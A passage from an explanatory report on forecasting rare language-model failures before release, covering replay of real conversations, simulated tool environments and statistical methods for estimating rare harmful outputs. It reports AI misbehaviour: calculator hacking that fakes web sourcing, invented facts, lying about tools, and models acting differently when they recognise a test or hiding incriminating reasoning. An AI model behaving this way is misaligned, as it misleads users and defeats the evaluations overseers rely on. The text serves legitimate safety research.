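Replay also predicted the direction of change better than hard prompts did. Both methods were scored on nine kinds of forbidden content, and in 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of these cases, and hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the six errors with hard prompts came from extremism, where no model failed a hard prompt, so the test could not show any change. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Thirteen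 cases is a small sample, and some of the correct predictions rest on very small counts. For example, a forecast of 1.3 extremist answers per 100,000 corresponds to two or three cases in a sample of 200,000.

To estimate actual rates from hard prompts, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of misbehaviour (on logarithmic scales) relating the scores of three earlier models to their rates in use, then read off an estimate for GPT-5.4. An estimate based on only three points can easily be far off. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0. Replay gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories, and a statistical test slightly favoured it (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat that as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates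 after seeing the outcomes.

### Comparison with assuming that nothing changes

A forecaster could also skip testing and predict that each rate will stay where it was with the previous model. The researchers registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this rule, but the results did not support it. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

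The high correlation does not by itself show that replay improves forecasts, because kinds of misbehaviour that were common in one model are mostly common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a logarithmic correlation of just under 0.9 and a median error of about 1.5, whether one uses the replay forecasts or the old rates.

The scoring rule affects the verdict too. If graders flag K of N real answers and the forecast rate was p, the score per answer is

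−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

and lower is better. The score is low when the forecast made the observed count likely. It gives most weight to common misbehaviour, where a forecast that is off by a factor of two is wrong about many more answers. Replay underestimated invented facts by a factor of 2.5, and that one miss cost it about 70 times as much as it gained by beating the old rate on extremism. Without invented facts, replay would have come out ahead overall, and without its success on lying about tools it would have been much further behind. A single new model with 20 categories is too little evidence for a firm ranking.

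The researchers point out that replay did better where rates changed most. It beat a forecast of no change from the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. This is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because choosing categories that changed a lot guarantees that the no-change forecast is badly wrong in all of them. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

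Some of replay's errors are consistent, which makes them easier to correct. Its forecasts for harassment were a little over half the real rate for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer can replay the old model as well as the new one, then multiply the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new forecast to the old one, which cancels out a bias common to both. Replay put harassment at 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of those figures gives 54, closer to the true 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content slightly worse.

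Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, OpenAI compared replays in this way, using both GPT-5.5 and the new model to answer conversations from GPT-5.5. It forecast about the same amount of forbidden content overall, with a 40% rise in sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers) and a fall of roughly 40% in bad answers about mental health (from 0.03% to 0.02%). Only these two changes were significant at OpenAI's 10% threshold, which was not corrected for testing several categories, so either could be due to chance. OpenAI had also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, but it then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It says it will prioritise such checks in future.

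### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Users may then believe an answer is based on sources when it is only a calculation. *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (Williams, Raymond and Carroll, 2025) traced this behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and made up most of that model's deceptive behaviour in use.

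Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that the method can find new failures. When the researchers used GPT-5.1 to replay ordinary conversations from GPT-5, their automated audit found the behaviour, although GPT-5 had never shown it. A tester writing prompts by hand would have had little reason to look for it. But this is a single, retrospective example of a fairly common failure, so it is weak evidence that the audit would notice something subtler.

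Replay was much worse at forecasting the rate. It predicted that the rate would fall sixfold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate rose threefold, to 35.2. Chance can't explain an error of that size, because 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to three or four.

The researchers looked for the cause by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This replay has the right model and the right conversations, so any gap between its rate and the real one must come from the test environment (or from chance). The gap between that replay and the original forecast comes from the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

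r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first factor on the right measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, and the second measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. If one factor is 2 and the other 0.5, they cancel and the forecast looks perfect, so a good forecast does not prove that the simulation is faithful.

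The simulated environment caused most of the error for calculator hacking and most of the other large misses. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with the actual factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated answers through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible for calculator hacking, since a fault in how a model uses its browser may well depend on how the browser works. Later figures also support it. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 in July, the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content.

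Changes in conversations mattered less, but GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2 by only about three months and people used both for much the same things. Rates also drift while a model is in use. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI was also changing the model's instructions during that time. The researchers took GPT-5.2's conversations from a seven-week window that ended on 31 January, more than a month before GPT-5.4's release, and now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

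### Whether models recognise the test

A replay has a further advantage if models behave better when they notice they are being tested. OpenAI researchers wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Suppose a model invents facts in 300 of every 100,000 ordinary answers, and half as often when it recognises a test. The measured rate will be about 152 per 100,000 if it recognises 99% of the test prompts, and about 293 if it recognises 5%.

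In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For standard evaluations the share was between 98.9% and 100%, across public and private tests, exams and programming tasks. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. In many of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with homework.

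A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. The reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's wishes). It mentioned graders or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replays and 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On both measures, replays were much closer to real use than standard tests were, though not identical to it.

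This evidence concerns what one model wrote down or could tell when asked, but the problem remains a concern for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one reason not to treat an absence of observed failures as proof of reliability.

### Replaying work that uses tools

An ordinary chat is easy to replay because the text contains nearly everything the model needs. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, is harder to replay because it may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since. Developers also can't let an unreleased model repeat the session on live systems, because it might leak data or delete something.

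OpenAI's researchers used a second language model to play the part of the tools. They gave it four aids:

- the record of the original session, so that it could return the same result whenever the new model made the same call;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The session record also preserves unplanned events, such as a brief service outage, which are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The record helps less when the new model takes very different steps in the task.

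The researchers tested the simulation on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 had also simulated the tools, so a stronger judge might notice differences that it missed. But when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulation works.

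OpenAI has since used such simulations to compare models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. In the chat study, OpenAI's graders for dishonesty read the model's reasoning, and some of their definitions depended on it. For example, they counted an invented fact only if the reasoning indicated that it was untrue. If the graders in the Codex simulation worked the same way, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning reveals less. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

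### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside auditors have to take its word. The OpenAI researchers therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators had offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final answer for each.

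Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is modest, but the conversations were two to three years old and came from people using much weaker models. Old chats are therefore of some use for predicting how new models behave, enough to distinguish a failure that occurs in one answer in 1,000 from one that occurs in one in 50,000.

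Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error rose most for answers that conceal uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll tested five OpenAI models and found clearer limits to forecasting from old chats. For six kinds of misbehaviour that arise mainly when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, the forecast errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Even so, replaying WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

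Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which nobody can do with private conversations because companies don't share them. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. Ranking these models by their rate of misaligned answers gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score (a rank correlation of 0.97). One explanation is that everyday lapses and dangerous behaviour have common causes, which would help people predict serious harms from common ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday lapses too. They don't know which is right. Another limitation is that both judges they tried were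 OpenAI models, as were some of the models being judged.

### The rate below which a replay sees nothing

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, while a billion messages in real use would contain about 5,000.

The limit is higher for failures that nobody has thought of. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample. They calculated that a failure would almost certainly appear that often in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations they audited if its rate were at least about 2.9 per 100,000, or one in 35,000. They found no new kind of misbehaviour, which suggests that none exceeded that rate if the audit is as sensitive as they assumed. Calculator hacking is the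 only case that tests this assumption.

The researchers say the method would miss, for example, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A developer would need to replay 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The new model would have to answer all of them, and a grader would have to read every answer. At such low rates, the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

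The researchers suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for that choice, which is a form of importance sampling. This would still miss failures that arise only with a feature the old model lacked, because no recorded conversation would involve that feature.

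## Measuring rare answers to a single prompt

A replay gives the new model each prompt only once, but researchers can also fix one prompt and measure how often the model answers it badly. If the failure is rare, collecting enough ordinary answers would take too long, so they alter the model until it fails often, count the failures, and correct for the alteration. A few hundred answers may then be enough to estimate the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model doesn't fail in the same ways as the original.

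A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get a different answer each time. The per-prompt failure probability is the chance that one such answer shows the failure. Papers also call it elicitation probability or query risk. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to the prompt, and let h(x) be 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if not. Then the per-prompt failure probability is

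Q = Σ p(x) h(x)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The failure rate in real use, which a replay estimates, is the average of Q over all the prompts that people send.

### Why one answer per prompt misleads

Most safety tests take one answer, or a few, for each prompt. To see what this misses, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first took the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable next token. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request, and another model graded them all.

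| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In ordinary use, Llama-3.1-8B does not comply with three quarters of harmful requests. For many of these, a harmful answer appears only after thousands of attempts. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, about 700 attempts give an even chance of at least one harmful answer.

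Some of the 74% may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. However, Olmo-3-7B gave a flagged answer to only 17.9% of requests, so if false alarms are equally common for every model, they can explain at most about 18 percentage points of Llama's figure. The grader may produce more false alarms on Llama's answers than on Olmo's.

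Estimating these probabilities by sampling answers and counting failures can take a very large number of samples. If each estimate requires about 100 failures, a benchmark of 313 requests, each with a failure probability of one in 10,000, would need 313 million answers.

### Importance sampling by hand

Importance sampling draws answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the original in which the failure is common. It then gives each answer a weight that corrects for how much more or less likely the alteration made it. If q(x) is the probability that the proposal model gives answer x, then

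Q = Σ p(x) h(x)

 = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

 = the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over answers drawn from the proposal model

The second line multiplies and divides by q(x), so q(x) must be above zero for every failure the original model could produce. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the answer's weight. Researchers draw k answers from the proposal model, add up the weights of those that fail, and divide by k. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions approaches the true probability.

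Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers with one word. It says Canberra 99.9% of the time, and Sydney and Melbourne 0.05% each, so its failure probability is 0.1%. The table lists these probabilities alongside two possible proposal models.

| Answer | Original model | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 50% | 1.998 |
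| Sydney | 0.05% | 25% | 0.002 | 49.95% | 0.001 |
| Melbourne | 0.05% | 25% | 0.002 | 0.05% | 1 |

Ten answers from the good proposal might be five Canberras, three Sydneys and two Melbournes. The five failures have a weight of 0.002 each, so the estimate is 5 × 0.002 / 10 = 0.001, which is the true rate. With four failures the estimate would be 0.0008, and with six it would be 0.0012. A hundred answers from the proposal give a relative error of about 10%. Sampling from the original model would take about 100,000 answers to reach the same error.

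### When the proposal misses a way of failing

The poor proposal also fails half the time, but it almost always says Sydney. A hundred of its answers typically contain about 50 Sydneys and no Melbournes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 100 = 0.0005, half the true probability. About 5% of batches include a Melbourne, whose weight of 1 raises the estimate to about 0.0105, roughly ten times the true probability. The average over many batches is still correct, but researchers who draw only one batch will probably underestimate the risk. They would see no sign of the error, because the batch contains about 50 failures with identical weights.

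Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates these two sources of error. If r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, the estimate from n answers has a relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the true probability) of

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r] / n

The quantity χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different failures. It is calculated by squaring each failure's share of all failures under the original model, dividing by its share of all failures under the proposal, adding up the results and subtracting 1. It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor.

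The good proposal has an r of 0.5 and a χ² of 0, so its relative variance is 1/n, compared with 999/n for drawing answers from the original model. The poor proposal also makes failures 500 times as common as in the original model, but its χ² is about 249, so its relative variance is about 500/n. For the same precision, the good proposal needs about a thousandth as many answers as drawing from the original model, and the poor proposal needs about half as many.

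Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the proposal gives each token of a 200-token answer 5% less probability than the original does, the answer's weight is (1/0.95)^200, or about 28,500.

Mixing the original model into the proposal limits the damage. At each token, the mixture draws from

(1 − a) × q + a × p

where a is the original model's share. The mixture gives every token at least a times its original probability, so no one-token answer can have a weight above 1/a. Suppose a proposal says Melbourne only once in a million answers. The weight of a Melbourne is then 500, and a single one among 100 answers gives an absurd estimated failure probability of about 500%. If the original model's share is 20%, the weight is at most 5 and the same accident gives an estimate of about 5%. Mixing doesn't supply the missing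 failures, however. About 99 batches in 100 still contain no Melbourne and give half the true probability.

For an answer of t tokens, the limit on the weight rises to (1/a)^t, which soon becomes too large to be useful. Angell and colleagues therefore also switch models partway through an answer, so that the proposal writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. Tokens after the switch don't change the weight, because they have the same probability under both methods of sampling. If the original model's share a is 20% and the switch comes after three tokens, the weight can't exceed 125.

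### Steering the model towards failure

Angell and colleagues make their proposal models by steering, which shifts the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. They derive the direction of the shift from examples that contrast safe and unsafe behaviour. Stronger steering produces more failures, but also more answers that the original model would almost never give, which makes the weights vary more. The researchers draw a pilot batch of answers for a tenth of the requests and use it to set the steering strength, the original model's share and the switching point together. They choose the settings that give the most probability to the failures in that batch, counting each failure according to how likely it is under the original model.

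They then estimated each request's failure probability from 1,000 proposal answers, and most of the estimates agreed with a direct count from 10,000 ordinary answers. The method also worked on harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two failures. Overall, it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, and about 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000.

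Agreement with direct counts is weak evidence when failures are rare. If one of 10,000 sampled answers fails, the 95% interval for the true probability runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests with a direct count of zero, which include those with the rarest failures. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check by counting.

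### Training a proposal for one-in-a-billion events

Steering needs examples of the unsafe behaviour, which may not exist for a failure that nobody has seen. Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement with Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the original model to serve as the proposal. The training needs a signal to guide it before the first failure occurs. If the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. The signal can include some harmless cases, which only waste samples, but if it leaves out important ways of failing, the proposal would miss them too.

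The training maximises

signal − λ × (departure from the original model)

where the second term measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. If λ is too small, the proposal fixes on a few ways of failing, and if λ is too large, failures stay rare. The method adjusts λ during training by checking how even the weights in a batch are:

(sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights)

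This ratio is 1 if all n answers have equal weights and 1/n if one answer has all the weight. When it falls below a target, λ rises. Like any check on a single batch, this one can't detect failures that the proposal never produces.

To test the method, the researchers needed rare events whose true probability they could calculate. They mostly used the appearance of a chosen word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. A model assigns a probability to that word at every step, even when it writes something else, so texts without the word still help estimate how likely it is to appear. The estimate for one text is the sum of those probabilities up to the word's first appearance. If the word has a probability of one in a billion at each of 50 steps, the estimate is 50 in a billion. The resulting reference probabilities had relative errors of only about 1% for the rarest events.

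The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the trained proposal typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Including the computing used for training, the method still needed less than 1/800 as much computing as direct sampling.

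The method's advantage over direct sampling shrinks when an event can happen in more ways. Some tests required three words to appear, either in a set order or in any order. For the rarest event of each type, the method needed 2,090 times fewer samples than direct sampling when the order was fixed, but only 196 times fewer when it wasn't, because the proposal then had to cover every possible order. With training included, the method used 35 times less computation in the first case and 11 times less in the second. For events more common than about one in 10,000, direct sampling would have used less computation overall.

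These results are the strongest evidence that importance sampling can work for events as rare as one in a billion. But Yang and colleagues chose events like a word's appearance because they are easy to verify, and such events come with a smooth signal that nearly defines them, which harmful answers lack.

### Extrapolating from a failure made common

Importance sampling corrects for the alteration one answer at a time. Another approach measures the failure rate at several strengths of alteration and extends the trend back to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, illustrate it with a programming task. A model must write one line of Python that checks whether a user's secret token matches the expected one. The safe line calls a function that takes the same time whatever the input. The unsafe line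 uses a plain equality test, whose running time can reveal information about the secret. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write the safe line and wanted to know how much rarer the unsafe one had become.

A sample of 2,000 answers from each version of the model typically contains no failures. By the rule of three, each failure rate is then below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but we can't tell from these samples whether the training helped. Comparing the versions by counting failures takes a few hundred thousand answers.

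The method uses the change that the training made to the model's next-token probabilities, and reverses it. For each token, the researchers take the difference d between its log-probability before and after training. The amplified model gives the token a probability proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(α × d)

At α = −1 this is the trained model, and at α = 0 it is the model before training. When α is above zero, it is further in the unsafe direction than the model before training.

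In a simplified example, suppose the choice depends on one token, and the model picks the unsafe one 0.1% of the time before training and 0.01% after it. Training has then cut the odds of failure about tenfold, so each step of α in the other direction multiplies them by about ten. The failure rate is about 1% at α = 1, 9% at α = 2 and 50% at α = 3, and all of these can be measured with relatively few samples.

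On a logarithmic scale, extending a straight line back through the failure rates at α = 2 and α = 1 gives 0.11% for the model before training and 0.012% for the trained one, both close to the true rates. A line through the rates at α = 2 and α = 3 gives 0.30% and 0.055%, which are three and over five times too high. This line is too flat because growth in the failure rate has already slowed by then, as the rate can't exceed 100%. The measurements should therefore come from values of α where failures are common enough to count but still far from universal.

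An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, moves in steps between a model and a less safe variant, grades answers at several points, and fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates. Reichherzer and colleagues did something similar for the secret-token task, grading 4,096 answers at four strengths between α = 3 and α = 4.5. For both versions of the model, the line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which required about 87 times as many answers.

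ALE grades only one batch of answers. Before grading, it measures how far the amplified model's answers depart from the untrained model's, and uses this to estimate where the failure rate stops growing steadily and choose a suitable amplification strength. In the secret-token example, it chose α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 answers failed.

One measured rate gives the height of the line but not its slope. The slope comes from the failing answers, since the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate equals the average, over failing answers, of how fast each answer's own log-probability rises with α. The software has already computed the token probabilities needed for this. If α* is the chosen strength, P(α*) the failure rate there and s the slope, the estimated rate at any other strength β is

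P(β) = P(α*) × exp((β − α*) × s)

Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on 41 failure rates for short expressions and longer functions, some as low as a few in 100,000. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts. Estimates from a single batch were off by a median factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four smaller batches with the same total number of graded answers.

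The 41 cases exclude any with fewer than five failures in the direct count. They also exclude one task on which the amplified model failed more than half the time. The method now gives no estimate when this happens, but the researchers added that rule after collecting the direct counts for the task. Without the rule, the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high.

The batch used to fit the line can also be used for an importance-sampling estimate, so the study compares the two methods. On short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling with a separately chosen proposal was more accurate than ALE, with a median error of a factor of 1.19 against 1.36, but it needed about four times as many graded answers. On longer functions, importance sampling sometimes failed, as expected from the Melbourne example. One trained model wrote 21 faulty programs in 175,104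 answers, and none of them appeared among the amplified model's failures. Importance sampling put the rate at less than a fiftieth of its true value, while extrapolation overestimated it by about 30%.

Extrapolation also made large errors, including one estimate five times too high and another eight times too low. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so a large gap between their estimates is a useful warning. Agreement is less reassuring, because both depend on the same batch of amplified failures. An auditor can't check whether that batch includes all the important kinds of failure without doing the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

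### Sampling without an altered model

Two further methods draw every token from the original model and change only which texts they keep. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), the researchers give each text a score φ(x) for the property they care about, then sample texts with probability proportional to

p(x) × exp(−λ φ(x))

where a negative λ favours high scores. They can't draw from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text is a modified version of the one before. At each step they cut the current text at some point and let the model write a new ending. They always keep a version that moves the score in the favoured direction far enough, and otherwise keep it only some of the time. They then combine texts from chains with different values of λ, weighting them to recover the original distribution.

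The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories, with an index of reading difficulty as one of the scores. In the tails of the distribution, the method gave estimates with much smaller margins of error than 4.2 million directly sampled texts did. Many of the hardest-to-read texts it found repeated one syllable dozens of times, although the model assigned them a fairly high probability. The researchers had no independent reference for the rarest scores. When they doubled the length of the chains, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly 100%, so only their order of magnitude is likely to be right.

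A Markov chain can also get stuck, because small edits rarely lead from one kind of text to a very different one. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their word-appearance events, using more computation than their own competing method used. It found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since they were comparing it with a method they had developed.

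*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead redistributes sampling effort while the model is still writing. The method starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals, and uses the model's internal activity to group them by how likely each seems to end in failure. It copies answers in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large groups that seem unlikely to, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

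For example, 100 half-written answers might start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them might look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If ten of the dangerous-looking copies end in failure, the estimated probability is 0.004. The estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is useless. Because each of the m groups gets about the same number of answers, no answer can count for more than about m times what it would in direct sampling. A failure that starts out looking harmless can therefore distort the estimate much less than a missed failure does in importance sampling. But the copied answers share their opening words, so ten failures among them are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

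The table compares the four methods whose tests this section has described in most detail.

| Method | What it alters | What it needs | How its developers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, Angell and colleagues | Internal activity | Model weights and examples of unsafe behaviour | 10,000 direct answers per prompt, for rates down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment, Yang and colleagues | Model weights | Model weights and a smooth signal, but no failing examples | Precise reference values, down to one in a billion |
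| ALE, Reichherzer and colleagues | Next-token probabilities | Full token probabilities from two versions of the model | Direct counts, down to a few in 100,000 |
| Markov chain, Dorman and colleagues | Which texts the sampler keeps | Answers from the model and a smooth score | 4.2 million direct samples, with no reference for the rarest scores |

The best method also depends on which errors matter more. Squared relative error gives an estimate of zero a score of 1 and an estimate ten times too high a score of 81, so it favours methods that underestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually rather overestimate the risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a measure that lets users set how heavily to penalise underestimates and remains finite for an estimate of zero. The paper compares methods on a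 related problem, estimating the chance that a random input makes a very small model produce a particular token. When underestimates were penalised more heavily, the method that was usually better under equal penalties could do worse than one that tended to overestimate.

### Limits in practice

Most of these methods require a model's weights or full token probabilities, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors usually lack for the leading commercial ones. The exception is the Markov chain method, which needs only finished answers. The detailed tests also used models that are small by current standards, and an altered version of a much larger model might not fail in the same ways as the original.

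Grading errors matter more as failures get rarer. In the Australian example, the correct answer, Canberra, has a weight of about 2 under the good proposal. If the grader wrongly flags one Canberra answer in a sample of 100, the estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.021. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. Measuring a rate of one in a million therefore requires a grader with a false-alarm rate well below that.

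Exact tests can also count the wrong thing. In one programming task that Reichherzer and colleagues used, a program failed if it did not safely reject a malicious file. For two of the trained models, every failure in the direct counts came from a program that loaded files safely but did not handle the resulting error as the test required.

The tests also covered only single answers, most of them short. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to models that reason before answering and to longer conversations, but each extra token adds another factor to the weight. Conversations also need a simulated user to write the replies, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

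These numbers are hard to use as forecasts mainly because they apply to one exact wording. Angell and colleagues used xAI's Grok-3 to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in 8 million to 28% under the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but direct sampling confirmed that many were real. Across 100 requests, 11% of the original wordings drew at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the worst paraphrases.

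A developer who estimates that one wording of a request gets a harmful answer one time in 8 million therefore knows very little about the risk from users who ask for the same thing in their own words. Forecasting that risk requires estimates for many prompts and a way to extend them to untested prompts.

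## Forecasting risk across prompts nobody has tried

Researchers can estimate the risk from untested prompts by measuring how the highest failure rate in a sample rises as the sample grows. If the riskiest of 100 prompts draws a bad answer one time in 1,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts does so one time in 100, the riskiest of 10,000 probably fails even more often. Jones and colleagues found that this growth is often regular enough to extrapolate, even from a sample in which every answer was harmless.

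The approach assumes that dangerous prompts are extreme versions of ordinary ones. If a prompt triggers a failure for a reason that milder prompts don't share, results from those prompts won't help predict it.

### How records grow with the sample

Extreme value theory is the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from perhaps fifty years of river records. The average of many independent draws follows a bell curve almost regardless of how the individual draws are distributed. Extreme value theory rests on a similar result for the largest draw, whose distribution, under fairly general conditions and after rescaling, approaches one of only three shapes.

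The shape depends on how quickly large values become rare. If they stay fairly common, as with personal wealth, each tenfold increase in the sample multiplies the record by roughly the same factor. If values have a hard ceiling, the record approaches it. The Gumbel family, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, lies between these two cases and includes the exponential distribution. For an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the largest of 100 values is typically about 4.6, the largest of 1,000 about 6.9 and the largest of 10,000 about 9.2. Each tenfold increase adds 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so the first two records are enough to forecast the rest.

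### A straight line through the ten worst prompts

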